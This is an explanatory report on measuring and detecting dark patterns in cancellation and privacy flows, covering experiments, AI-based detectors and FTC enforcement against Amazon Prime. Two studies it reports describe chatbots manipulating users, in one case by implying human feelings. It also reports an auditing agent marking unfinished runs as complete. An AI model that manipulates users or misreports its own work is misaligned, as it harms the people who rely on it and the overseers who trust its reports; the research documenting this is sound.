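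Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues took the first approach in *The transaction test*. They asked 7,430 people in six European countries how many euros it was worth to them to keep their data from being sold. Each person then chose between two entertainment packages, one that protected their data and a cheaper one that sold it. The discount was always €2.50 less than the value the person had put on protection, so someone who valued it at €4 was offered €1.50 off to give it up. Taking the discount contradicted the person's stated preference, and the researchers paid people more if they chose consistently.

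On the plain page, 38% of people still made the inconsistent choice. With dark patterns, the share rose to 47%, and hidden information had the largest effect, at 12 points. Even when nobody is manipulating them, people misjudge what they want, misread the offer or change their minds, so their choices often don't match their stated intentions. An auditor therefore needs to compare the company's page with a plain one. An auditor who tested only the company's page and found 47% inconsistency would be blaming the company for errors that mostly occur anyway.

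This approach also helps with the objection that honest persuasion changes choices too. A clear explanation of a cheaper plan might keep many customers, and a test that treats every change as manipulation would flag it. In a second experiment, Bogliacino and colleagues assigned each participant a value for data protection and paid them according to the package they chose. They tested two pages with the same emotional wording and coloured button. Inconsistent choices rose by 18 points when the page promoted the worse package and fell by 15 when it promoted the better one, so a test for any change in behaviour would have flagged both pages.

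A page that guilt-trips people into a choice matching their earlier answer still passes this test, though someone who objects to the pressure itself may call it manipulative. People also can't account for an offer they don't know about when they state their intentions in advance. For a retention offer, it would be better to ask customers beforehand what price would make them stay, and then check whether they accept worse terms.

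Regret is easier to measure, since it takes only a survey afterward, but people can't regret a choice they don't know they made. In a controlled experiment with consent dialogs, people who saw a highlighted default button agreed to more data uses and remembered their choice less accurately than the control group. They also regretted it more often once the researchers had reminded them of it. Without that reminder, a satisfaction survey might have shown little wrong. Regret can also overstate manipulation, because people regret plenty of purchases they made freely. As with intentions, the useful figure is how much more regret the company's version produces than the plain one.

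Offering people the choice again avoids relying on what they say. A card replacement does roughly this, because subscribers have to enter the new number to continue. But that step is also friction, and some customers who leave when their card changes may have valued the service and not got round to doing it. People may also confirm a choice that doesn't reflect what they value. Bogliacino and colleagues showed some participants a summary of their choice and asked them to confirm or change it, and inconsistency with their earlier valuations stayed at 47%. A company could cite such confirmations as proof that its customers were happy, although those valuations suggest otherwise. A fairer second offer would state the consequences plainly and require an active yes or no, so that neither answer is the default.

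Asking people what they think a button does can reveal misunderstandings that all three measures might miss. Farronato and colleagues found that 52.2% of their participants wrongly believed that closing a consent banner rejected cookies. After accounting for these beliefs, they estimated that about 30% of people meant to reject cookies, both on the assigned sites and in ordinary browsing. From the click data alone, many of these people would have appeared to have no preference.

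### How many people a test needs

An auditor testing a cancellation flow can avoid much of this uncertainty by telling every participant to cancel the subscription. Anyone still subscribed at the end has failed the task, whatever they might have wanted as a real customer. The failure rate measures how often the flow stops people who are trying to cancel, but not how many real customers willingly change their minds.

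Suppose 90% succeed with the plain flow and the auditor wants to be able to detect a fall to 85%. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The value z₁ is 1.96 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the test's power). The calculation is then

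n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 682

A slightly more exact formula gives 686 people per group, so the auditor should plan for about 690 per group, or 1,380 in all, and recruit more if some recordings are likely to be unusable.

The number of people needed per group grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87.5% takes about 2,500 people per group, while detecting an effect as large as that of Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild version would take only about 110. Small effects can still matter. If a million people try to leave a service each year, a 5-point fall would keep 50,000 of them from leaving.

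A company can hide an effect by running a small test and reporting that it found no significant difference. With 100 people per version, a real fall from 90% to 85% would go undetected about four times in five. Auditors should ask for the range of effects that the data cannot rule out. They should also decide before the test which groups of customers they want to compare, because detecting the same 5-point fall among older customers alone requires another 690 older customers per version.

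### Would real customers behave the same way?

Luguri and Strahilevitz varied the price to address a objection companies will probably raise, that people are careless in experiments because nothing is at stake. Raising the monthly charge after the free period from $8.99 to $38.99 did not significantly change how many people accepted. However, the first charge was six months away, and people may have doubted that a survey would really bill them.

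The consent-banner study gives a better check because people's choices had real consequences and it observed them both on assigned sites and in their own browsing. Hiding the reject button lowered the rejection rate by almost twice as many percentage points on the assigned sites as in people's own browsing. But relative to the original rejection rates, the falls were similar, at 74% and about 67%. An imitation flow may therefore give a reasonable estimate of the proportion of people that friction deters, but a poor estimate of how many customers it deters in practice.

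Survey panel members may also differ from a company's customers. They are paid to complete forms, which could make them more practised than ordinary customers or more impatient. Random assignment puts both kinds of people in both groups, so the comparison within the panel is still valid, but the result may not hold for the company's customers. Fewer than half of the 1,227 people who started Farronato and colleagues' study produced usable data, and people willing to install a research extension probably worry less than average about tracking. The newspaper experiment avoided this problem by testing the newspaper's own readers. A company that rejects panel evidence could check it by running the plain flow on a random share of its customers.

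### Seeing the trick is not enough

Dark patterns can work even on people who are trying to protect their privacy. In the imitation streaming service, half of the participants had instructions to choose the most private settings throughout, but the dark patterns still led many of them to give up data. This is evidence against another argument companies can make, that customers who recognise a manipulative design can look after themselves.

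Part of the difficulty is noticing the design. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted dark patterns into live shopping, travel and media sites and asked 29 people to complete tasks on them. Most never realised that the researchers had added anything. Participants avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but guilt-inducing wording and misleading visual emphasis more than 85% of the time. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the larger experiments, in which concealment also worked better than colour.

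People's ability to notice manipulation can also differ from their ability to resist it. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. Without any help, people followed its manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. Brief warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7% but didn't make people better at flagging the manipulative messages. Across the study, 80% of participants flagged none. People most often flagged messages in which the chatbot implied it had human feelings or experiences, but they still went along with these messages 73.3% of the time.

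In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people manipulative and neutral chatbot replies side by side. Most resisted the manipulation when they recognised it, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred the manipulative replies because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. Asking users whether they spotted a dark pattern therefore can't replace measuring what they did, and asking whether they liked the experience is probably even worse.

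## Scanning many sites automatically

Running an experiment on one company's flow can take weeks, and an enforcer may be responsible for thousands of companies. Researchers have therefore built software that looks for dark patterns without a person watching every screen. False alarms lower a detector's precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct, and missed cases lower its recall, which is the share of real cases it finds.

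### From page text to language models

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) ran the first large scan, reported in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. They built a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, and ran it on about 11,000 English-language shopping sites. It selected sizes and colours, put products in the basket and continued towards the checkout, saving the text it found. Removing duplicates left 1.3 million pieces of text, which software grouped by wording into 10,277 clusters. The researchers read through the clusters and visited the sites behind the suspicious ones.

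"Dark Patterns at Scale" reported 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites crawled. The paper called this a lower bound because its method read only text. Nearly three quarters of the cases were low-stock messages, countdown timers or notices about what other shoppers were doing. Only 31 involved a subscription that was hard to cancel, but the crawler visited product, basket and checkout pages and never tried to cancel anything. Even buying was hard to automate, and the crawler reached the checkout from only 66 of 100 test pages.

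Later detectors worked from images. *AidUI* (Mansur and Salma, 2023) describes software that searches screenshots for visual and verbal cues to ten dark patterns. On 258 screenshots from apps and websites, the software had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.67, so about a third of its alarms were wrong and it missed about a third of the patterns. By 2025, researchers were giving screenshots to multimodal language models, which process images as well as text. *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* (2025) combines such a model with a simpler yes-or-no classifier.

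### What one screen leaves out

A screenshot can show a preselected box or a faint button, but not the order of steps in a flow. The woman with the video subscription had already asked to cancel when the half-price offer appeared. In a single screenshot, that offer looks like an ordinary promotion, and the password request looks like an ordinary security check. Only a recording of the whole flow shows that both stood between her and cancelling, and that a phone number came after them.

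The data-broker sites that Sun and colleagues studied are full of friction of this kind. A link labeled as handling privacy requests looks fine until someone follows it to a form that only stops the sale of data. One page of a site may list email as a valid way to send requests while another allows only a web form. Some forms take one identifier at a time, so a person with two email addresses has to complete the process twice. Others show certain fields only after the visitor selects California as their state, so a screenshot taken when the form first loads omits them.

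Some deception can be detected only by watching a site over time. For example, a countdown clock looks the same whether the offer ends at zero or starts again. Mathur and colleagues therefore had their crawler return to suspicious sites every four hours for five days. With checks like this, they identified 234 instances of deception on 183 sites.

### An agent that works through the flow

Sun and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could follow a flow from page to page and judge it along the way. They took 475 website links from California's register of data brokers and dropped 19 that did not load, leaving 456 sites. Their agent used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to control a web browser on a server in California. On each site, it followed the privacy links at the bottom of the page, listed the ways to request a copy of one's data, and filled in the request form far enough to reveal its fields,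 without submitting it.

The agent then marked each of eight dark patterns as present or absent. For every pattern it reported, it had to supply the page address, the exact wording and the action that revealed it, so that a person could check the finding.

Two annotators had already labelled 100 of the sites using the two-question test. They still disagreed at times after calibration (kappa was 0.74), and one of them labelled the last 60 sites alone. The agent's scores leave out six patterns, including false hierarchy and dead ends, that appeared on fewer than 20 of the 100 sites.

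The researchers compared four prompts, each of which added something to the one before.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and definitions | 70.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Plus the role of an auditor for a regulator | 63.6% | 49.9% | 73.3% |
| Plus example cases | 83.5% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning in each example | 86.7% | 88.0% | 74.4% |

Telling the model that it was an auditor led it to find more of the real cases, but half of its alarms were now false. Accuracy, the share of all present-or-absent labels that were right, fell to 63.6%, about what a program would score by marking every pattern absent on every site. The examples helped most, raising precision by 30 percentage points while hardly changing recall. The further gain from step-by-step reasoning was small enough to be due to chance.

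The best scores are probably optimistic. Sun and colleagues drew many of their example cases from the 100 labelled sites, removing the details of individual brokers, then used the same sites to test the agent and choose the best prompt. Detectors often do worse on material that wasn't used to design them. The accuracy of the agent's explanations may also be overstated. With the best prompt, 98.5% were accurate, but the researchers scored only the explanations for correct labels. The figure therefore doesn't measure how convincing the explanations for incorrect labels sound.

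### Where the agent missed friction

The agent's performance varied widely between patterns. It did well with friction visible on a single screen. It detected barriers, such as a demand for a passport scan, with 91% precision and 86% recall. For added steps, both were above 90%.

Hidden information was much harder to detect, with a precision of 85% and a recall of only 40.5%. The published rates imply that people had marked hidden information on 42 of 93 sites, and that the agent flagged 20 sites, 17 of them correctly. Of the 73 sites it cleared, 25 did hide information, which is more than a third of the 68 cases the agent missed across all eight patterns.

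Some companies hid information by styling links to look like ordinary text or by putting instructions inside sections that visitors had to expand. Others presented a section as a full guide to privacy rights but left out a way of making requests that appeared elsewhere on the site. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent did not always open everything, and that what it read early on may have dropped out of the model's limited working memory. They propose that, before making any judgement, the agent should expand every section and keep a structured record of what it sees.

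Another reason may be that the agent received the page's code as well as its image, and a disguised link is still easy to recognize in the code. A detector that finds things more easily than people do will tend to underestimate how well a company has hidden them.

The agent's main problem with privacy mazes was false alarms. It found 16 of the 22 mazes that people had marked, but mazes also accounted for 10 of its 27 false alarms across all patterns. Its 62% precision on mazes is too low for anyone to rely on a flag without retracing the route.

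### Correcting for missed cases

Sun and colleagues next ran the agent on the other 356 sites, which nobody had labelled. It flagged hidden information on 21.1% of those it completed. That figure is far too low as an estimate of the share of brokers hiding information, because the agent misses most cases.

The error rates allow a correction. Let q be the share of sites flagged, P the precision, R the recall and x the true share. The agent correctly flags a share qP of all sites, because P is the part of its alarms that is right. It also correctly flags a share xR, because R is the part of the real cases that it finds. These are the same sites, so qP = xR, and

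x = qP/R = 0.211 × 0.85 / 0.405 ≈ 0.44

The table applies the same correction to all eight patterns. "Visual prominence" here means that something, such as a large sign-up button, draws attention away from the control the user needs.

| Pattern | Precision | Recall | Sites flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating barriers | 91.3% | 85.7% | 48.6% | 52% |
| Hidden information | 85.0% | 40.5% | 21.1% | 44% |
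| Information without context | 93.3% | 75.7% | 34.5% | 43% |
| Feedforward ambiguity | 94.1% | 76.2% | 25.2% | 31% |
| Conflicting information | 95.7% | 71.0% | 20.1% | 27% |
| Privacy mazes | 61.5% | 72.7% | 20.1% | 17% |
| Visual prominence | 84.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 17% |
| Adding steps | 95.2% | 90.9% | 15.2% | 16% |

Hidden information moves from fourth place to second. The correction lowers the estimates for privacy mazes and visual prominence, because the agent's false alarms outnumbered the cases it missed.

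All of this assumes that the error rates from the labelled sites also apply to the new ones. That is reasonable, because both groups come from the same register and the agent did not change. But the agent was given examples from the labelled sites, and if its recall is lower on unfamiliar ones, the true share of sites with hidden information is higher still. The recall figure is also based on only 42 cases, and the uncertainty from that alone means the true share could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

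Sun and colleagues also publish prevalence figures for the labelled sites, in a column headed "ground truth". The column can't be showing human labels, because it gives 21.1% for hidden information, which people found on 42 of 93 sites (45%). It appears to hold the agent's own flags. For conflicting information it gives 26.1%, which matches the 23 of 88 sites the agent flagged, whereas people marked 31. Seven of the eight figures are closer to the agent's flags than to the human labels. The figure for hidden information is also 21.1% on the new sites, so a reader who took the column for human labels would wrongly conclude that the agent's count needed no correction.

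An auditor can avoid relying on old error rates by having people check a random sample of the new sites, including some that the agent cleared. Reviewers who check only flagged sites can estimate the agent's precision but not its recall.

### Runs that only looked complete

A detector can't assess a flow it hasn't finished, and the agent was unreliable at recognizing whether it had finished. On the 100 labelled sites, the software recorded 95% of runs as complete, including some in which the agent had stopped partway through a form or never pressed the button for the next page. Sun and colleagues then required the agent to classify anything that had blocked it and give evidence, and they counted any run with such a report as a failure. Completion fell to 87%. On the 356 new sites, it fell from 89% to 79% with the same change. The stricter check still relies on the agent's own account, although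 the researchers found few errors in it during pilot tests.

The causes of failure across both groups were:

- automation problems such as browser crashes and timeouts (26.7%)
- security barriers, including tests meant to keep out automated visitors (25.8%)
- forms that the agent reached but could not fully open up (24.4%)
- failure to find any way to make a request (10.1%)
- instructions in formats the agent could not use, such as some PDFs (7.8%)
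- breakdowns in the agent's own planning or output (5.1%)

A stronger model might complete more of the forms, but it would not by itself fix crashed browsers or give an auditor the right to evade security tests. Sun and colleagues chose not to disguise their agent or bypass such tests. This limits how much of the web an open audit can reach, and a company could add its own barriers to avoid being audited.

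The sites the agent could not finish may also be worse than the rest. The researchers recorded a failed run when the agent could not find how to make a request, though they acknowledge that the site may have hidden the route. The corrected estimate for all 356 sites would drop from 44% to about 35% if none of the unfinished sites hid information, and rise to about 56% if all of them did. Anyone publishing a scan should report the share of unfinished sites beside the main result.

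The method costs about $0.52 per broker, or less than $250 for the whole register. Sun and colleagues ran it once on each site, but an auditor could afford to run it several times and see how much the answers vary.

### Weaker evidence from two other tests

Cuvin and colleagues tested detection separately from their main work on how dark patterns steer agents. At each step of a task, they gave each of four language models a screenshot and the page's text, and asked it to identify any dark pattern. The models were right on 32% to 71% of steps, and identified the pattern at least once in 63% to 73% of tasks.

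GPT-4o was the least accurate model step by step, yet it caught the dark pattern in the largest share of tasks. The whole-task score may reward guessing, because a model that raises alarms freely has several chances to be right once. We can't tell from these results, because every task counted had a dark pattern and so there is no false-alarm rate. Cuvin and colleagues could have measured one, since they had built plain versions of 600 of their tasks. They assumed a perfect detector when they tested warnings as a defence for agents, and their own detection scores suggest that such warnings would help less in practice. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

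The best reported results come from Pandey (2026), in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces*. His software combines a crawler with layout rules and a classifier for manipulative wording. On 2,100 web pages, it reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88.

Half of those pages contained dark patterns, so the precision is hard to apply to real websites, where the share of harmless pages may be different. The two scores imply that the software wrongly flagged nearly 9% of the harmless pages. At the same error rates, if an auditor scanned 1,000 pages and 100 of them contained dark patterns, the software would catch 88 of those but also flag about 78 of the 900 harmless pages, so its precision would be 53%.

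Pandey gives a miss rate of about 9%, but a recall of 0.88 means that the software missed 12% of the pages with dark patterns, or 6% of all pages. He links to neither the pages nor the code, so nobody else can resolve the discrepancy. The software also misses patterns that appear several clicks into a site, where cancellation friction tends to be. One of its rules flags obstruction only when a task takes more than three extra clicks. If "extra" means compared with signing up, the rule would not flag most of the news subscriptions that Sheil and colleagues cancelled.

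### What enforcers need from a detector

These tools would need more than lower error rates to be useful to an enforcer. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners in the European Union between January and April 2025, all with direct experience of detecting dark patterns. Three worked at consumer protection agencies, three at data protection agencies, and one each at a policy-making organisation, a non-governmental organisation and a business.

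Regulators' first difficulty is capacity. One consumer protection official said they "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". Agencies use software mainly to sweep a market and choose which companies to examine, and people do most of the work after that. A tool that delivers thousands of unsorted alarms can therefore slow an agency down. Agencies also tend to run campaigns against one practice or in one sector, so the interviewees found detectors that look for every kind of dark pattern too general.

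The study found that the name of a pattern has no legal weight. An official has to show that a particular screen breaks a particular legal provision, and few academic tools connect the two. Detectors for cookie banners are the main exception, because European law on consent is specific there. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a preselected box does not count as consent, so software can look for that box.

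Evidence also has to hold up if the company challenges it. The interviewees wanted time-stamped screenshots or recordings, and a traceable record of how the agency reached its conclusion from the page. Rossi and Parkin examined nine tools and found that the data these tools collect usually has no time stamps. Several interviewees also wanted open-source software, which they could inspect and run under their own control. Tools built on a commercial language model are harder to inspect and control, and they raise concerns about sending confidential case material to an outside company.

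Interviewees differed in their opinions of language models. One official was surprised that a model had found more possible dark patterns than the agency's staff, and thought many of its suggestions were worth considering, though the staff sometimes disagreed with them. Others reported that models invented findings, such as claiming that information was missing when it was there. No interviewee thought that a legal process could rely on software alone. Some facts also can't be checked by scanning a site. For example, an agency needs the company's stock records to prove that "only two left" is false.

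The researchers found these nine people through personal contacts and recommendations, and so small a group can't represent every regulator. They also spoke before Sun and colleagues had built their agent, which meets some of their demands by keeping screenshots, a video of the session and the exact words behind each finding. But the agent relies on a commercial model, and its labels come from an academic ontology that courts don't have to follow.

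The agent also lists every way that a broker offers to make a request, which is closer to what an official could use than its labels are. Sun and colleagues note that California's privacy law requires companies to provide at least two. A reviewer can check the claim "this site offers only a web form" against that rule in a few minutes, but would first have to argue for the claim "this site creates barriers".

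## Proving it to an enforcer: the cases so far

Few laws mention friction, so enforcers usually rely on broader ones. In the United States, most cancellation cases rest on two statutes. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The 2010 Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) covers online sales in which the company treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. These arrangements, known as negative options, include automatic renewals and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions.

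Rijo (2026), in *Explaining negative option billing*, sets out the three duties that ROSCA places on a company:

- It must disclose the important terms before it obtains the customer's billing information.
- It must get the customer's express informed consent before charging.
- It must provide a simple way to stop the recurring charges.

The statute doesn't define "simple" or limit the number of clicks. Liability doesn't depend on why a company built its flow as it did, so a company can break the law without meaning to. But to collect a civil penalty, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that a reasonable company would have known.

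### Six clicks to leave Amazon Prime

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, a membership that covers delivery, video and other services and then cost $139 a year. It accused Amazon of enrolling people without their informed consent and of making it hard for them to leave. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the cancellation flow that Amazon used in the United States from 2016 until about April 2023. On a computer, the shortest route from Amazon's home page was as follows:

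1. Open the account menu and choose "Prime Membership", the eleventh entry in the third column.
2. Click "Manage Membership" to reveal three options.
3. Click "End Membership", which did not end the membership but opened the first of three further pages.
4. Go past a summary of the services used and links to deals, videos and music, and click "Continue to Cancel".
5. Go past offers of annual payment and discounts, with a warning about what cancelling would affect, and click "Continue to Cancel" again.
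6. Choose "End Now", the last of five options on the final page.

The FTC described cancelling as a "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option" process and compared it with the one or two clicks needed to join. On a phone, it took at least eight clicks. Customers could join through a Fire TV device but couldn't cancel there.

Six clicks is not unusual, though. Sheil and colleagues found that a Texan cancelling a news subscription online also needed six clicks on average. An auditor with only a click count could have shown that leaving Prime took more effort than joining, but would have struggled to show that Amazon was worse than other companies.

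Much of the difficulty came from the links and buttons on the three pages, most of which took customers out of the flow without cancelling their membership. "Remind Me Later" appeared four times. For years, the button that led from the first page to the second had a label such as "Cancel My Benefits", although it didn't cancel anything. Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021 after the European Commission raised concerns, but American customers didn't get the new label until October 2022. According to the FTC, an internal working group had reported that some customers abandoned the flow because they thought they had already cancelled.

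### What Amazon's staff already knew

Amazon internally called its Prime cancellation flow Iliad, which the FTC read as a reference to Homer's epic about a long war. The FTC alleged that Amazon judged Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites leaked documents in which cancellations fell by 14% after the project began. Other changes to Prime may explain part of the fall, since the figure only compares cancellations before and after. Amazon told Vice that the FTC's claims were false.

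Usage records were more informative. The FTC had evidence that many people who entered the flow and failed to cancel used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days, and that people who failed to cancel hadn't pressed a button to keep their membership and might just have gone to another page. Some may have changed their minds, but someone who had decided to keep Prime would probably have pressed that button or used the service during those 90 days.

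The most damaging experiments were on Prime sign-up. In 2018, Amazon staff tested a clearer sign-up page on a small group of customers. They changed the enrollment button from "Get FREE two-day shipping" to "Start your 30-day ...", relabeled the refusal link "No Thanks", and moved the price and renewal terms out of the small print. Fewer people joined, and the Prime division ended the project.

The FTC alleged that this happened repeatedly. At a June 2019 meeting, a senior executive told staff to improve the page, but only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020, Amazon introduced several of the clearer features across the United States. Sign-ups fell, Prime looked likely to miss its financial goals, and that December two executives decided to restore the old version permanently.

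An auditor testing outsiders can show that a clearer page leads fewer people to join, but it takes company records to show decisions like these, in which executives saw such a page work, knew why staff wanted it and went back to the old one because it brought in more members. Amazon changed several features at once in September 2020, so its results couldn't show which change mattered most. The FTC didn't need to know that to argue that the executives understood the problem.

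A 2021 memorandum applied similar reasoning to cancellation. It discussed how easy leaving should be and the possibility of giving some customers a simple route "while taking others through a longer path". Amazon made no change at that point. If it had, an auditor with one test account might have recorded the simple route and found nothing wrong.

### How the FTC got the documents

The FTC demanded information from Amazon in March 2021. It alleged that Amazon proposed to search the files of only eight of the roughly 500 employees who might have had relevant material, and handed over fewer than 9,000 documents in the first year. The investigators had temporarily agreed to those limits because they didn't know which employees or project names to ask about.

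In March 2022, Business Insider published information that current and former employees had leaked. The FTC found that much of it was missing from what Amazon had supplied. It then issued wider demands and received most of the documents after October 2022. According to the FTC, the gaps might have gone unnoticed without the article.

The FTC also accused Amazon of marking ordinary business discussions as confidential legal advice, which companies can usually withhold. One employee wrote that clarity was a "privileged and confidential" subject. So the case depended on employees recording their concerns, someone leaking them, and investigators then knowing what to request.

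### The question the jury never answered

On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled on the parts of the case that he could decide without a trial. His *Order* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) sets out both sides' evidence, and Amazon's defence was more substantial than the internal quotations suggest.

Amazon first argued that ROSCA didn't apply, because a customer accepts Prime once, by clicking a button, and later payments only carry out that agreement. The judge disagreed because membership continues until the customer acts to stop it. He also rejected Amazon's arguments that ROSCA was too vague to enforce and restricted the company's freedom of speech.

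The judge found that Amazon had breached ROSCA in one way, by obtaining customers' billing information before showing them the terms of Prime. This breach had nothing to do with friction. Images of the pages, in the order customers saw them, were enough to prove it. A careful outsider could have collected the same evidence with a test account.

Whether cancelling was simple was much harder to settle. The FTC argued that "simple" meant easy, but the judge adopted Amazon's definition, "readily understood or performed", which came from a dictionary of 2010, the year of the statute. The FTC pointed to the misleading "End Membership" button, the three further pages on which customers had to confirm their decision, the usage records, and an internal statement that Iliad's goal was to retain members who tried to cancel. Amazon had its own empirical evidence that people could find, understand and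 complete the flow, and evidence that other digital memberships used similar processes, which customers would recognise.

Amazon also argued that customers had at least four other ways to cancel, including phone and online chat. The FTC replied that hardly anyone used them. The judge considered that relevant, because people can't readily understand a method they have never heard of. Auditors should therefore check how many customers use each cancellation method, as well as how many methods exist.

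The judge decided that a reasonable jury could side with either party on whether cancelling was simple, so he left the question for trial. He also left a jury to decide whether the sign-up pages were clear and whether people had given informed consent. On consent, Amazon attacked the methods of a survey the FTC relied on. The judge admitted the survey anyway, because such criticisms affect how much weight a jury should give it. A properly conducted study can therefore reach a jury despite objections to its sample or wording.

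The internal documents mattered most in deciding whether executives were personally liable. The judge held that two of them, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be liable for any violations by Amazon during their time in charge, because they had authority over the flows and had repeatedly received reports of customers' problems. The FTC didn't have to prove that they intended to defraud anyone. The judge left it to the jury to decide whether a third executive, who had been less involved, would also be liable.

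### What the settlement changed

The trial opened the following week, and the two sides settled within days. The best-documented friction case in the United States therefore ended with no verdict or ruling on whether the six-click flow was simple.

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Amazon and the two executives neither admitted nor denied the allegations, except as stated in the *Stipulated Order* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025). Del Rey (2025), in *Why Amazon actually got off easy*, put the total at about 13 days of Amazon's profit and quoted the company's statement that it and its executives had "always followed the law".

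The FTC estimated that 35 million people had suffered unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. The order caps each refund at $51, though the FTC described the refunds as full relief. Someone who had paid $139 for an unwanted year of Prime would get back a little over a third. The refunds cover June 2019 to June 2025, so people who gave up trying to cancel through Iliad during roughly its first three years get nothing for those years.

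The order relies on how much people used Prime, because nobody could establish what each of those millions of people had wanted. Refunds go automatically to people who joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three benefits in any 12-month period after enrolling. Others who used no more than ten can file a claim for unintended enrolment or a failed attempt to cancel. This test will miss some people who used Prime mainly because they were already paying for it, but it is far quicker than examining 35 million cases.

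The order's design requirements are much more specific for joining Prime than for cancelling it. Amazon must give customers a clear way to decline, without wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping". The sign-up button must refer to Prime, and every sign-up page must show the price and state that the membership renews. The cancellation process must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", and customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join. The order sets no maximum number of clicks and doesn't prohibit retention offers.

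Amazon had already shortened the flow in spring 2023. In its amended complaint, the FTC objected that the newer version still took five clicks on a computer and six on a phone. The order doesn't specify whether five clicks are acceptable, so an auditor checking Amazon's compliance would face much the same question the jury never decided.

The order also provides for an outside supervisor to check the refunds. The supervisor reviews payments and rejected claims and reports to the court every three months for 18 months, but has no duty to inspect the interface, which the FTC monitors. Amazon must submit a sworn report after one year. For five years it must also make and keep copies of every distinct screen in the American sign-up and cancellation processes, including any content behind links. The FTC may pose as customers without warning Amazon.

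These powers are useful, but a collection of screens doesn't show how many people saw each one or how many gave up there. The order's record-keeping list doesn't specifically mention experiment results. It does include all records needed to demonstrate compliance, and the FTC can demand other documents, so investigators could probably obtain the results, though they would again need to know what to ask for.

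### A cancellation rule that never took effect

The FTC had tried to replace the vague word "simple" with a comparison. In October 2024, it adopted a rule that would have required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up, in every medium. Rijo reports that the agency received nearly 70 complaints a day that year about subscriptions and similar practices, up from 42 in 2021.

Industry groups challenged the rule, and the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated it on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply. The court did so because the FTC hadn't published a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which it must do when a rule's economic impact exceeds $100 million. The judges didn't decide whether the government may require cancellation to be as easy as joining.

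Their decision brought back the FTC's 1973 rule. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that this rule covers only plans in which a seller announces a shipment and sends it unless the customer declines, as book clubs did. The decision did not affect ROSCA, so the Amazon case could continue.

The FTC restarted its rulemaking on 11 March 2026 with an advance notice, the earliest formal stage of making a rule. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the FTC included no draft text and asked whether a new rule was needed. The comment period ran until 13 April, according to AGG's *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026* (2026). The FTC would still have to propose a text and adopt a final version before companies had a new rule to follow.

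The result will also affect Amazon. Under its settlement, any new FTC rule on subscriptions replaces the order's duties on disclosure, consent, cancellation and design while the rule is in force. A rule weaker than the settlement would therefore loosen Amazon's obligations.

States and cities have filled part of the gap. California already required online cancellation for online subscriptions. Since July 2025, it has also required companies that show a retention offer on the web to display a prominent "click to cancel" button or link alongside it. This is easier to check than a general duty to make cancellation simple, because an auditor only has to look for the button or link on the page with the offer.

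New York City announced its own rule in July 2026, requiring that cancelling be as easy as signing up. Bode, in *click to cancel*, welcomed the rule but doubted it would be enforced, since states and cities often announce consumer protections and then lack the money to pursue large companies. Local rules also give companies a reason to show different flows to customers in different places, as the Wall Street Journal did with its Californian and Texan subscribers. An auditor therefore has to record where each test account appears to be.

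### Other American cases

In November 2024, a New York judge held that the cancellation process at SiriusXM, a satellite radio company, broke ROSCA's requirement that cancelling be simple. The state's attorney general had sued in December 2023 because subscribers had to talk to an agent by phone or online chat before they could leave. Cancelling took an average of 11.5 minutes by phone and 30 minutes by chat, according to the company's own records. The agents' retention offers and the waiting time were part of a procedure that every departing customer had to go through, so the attorney general didn't need to show that anyone had clicked the wrong button.

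The FTC's case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, concerned refunds and accidental purchases. The FTC alleged that Epic had used internal testing to make the cancel and refund features harder to find, and had ignored employees' concerns and more than a million complaints. Epic agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds. As in the Amazon case, the FTC used company tests and employee warnings to argue that a confusing design was deliberate.

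In March 2025, Cleo AI, a money-management app that offers cash advances, agreed to pay $17 million to settle FTC allegations that it exaggerated how much customers could borrow and how quickly, and that it wouldn't let them cancel their subscriptions while they still owed money on an advance. An auditor who tested the app with a debt-free account would have missed that obstacle. A lender has a legitimate interest in being repaid, but it could keep the debt open and still stop charging for the subscription.

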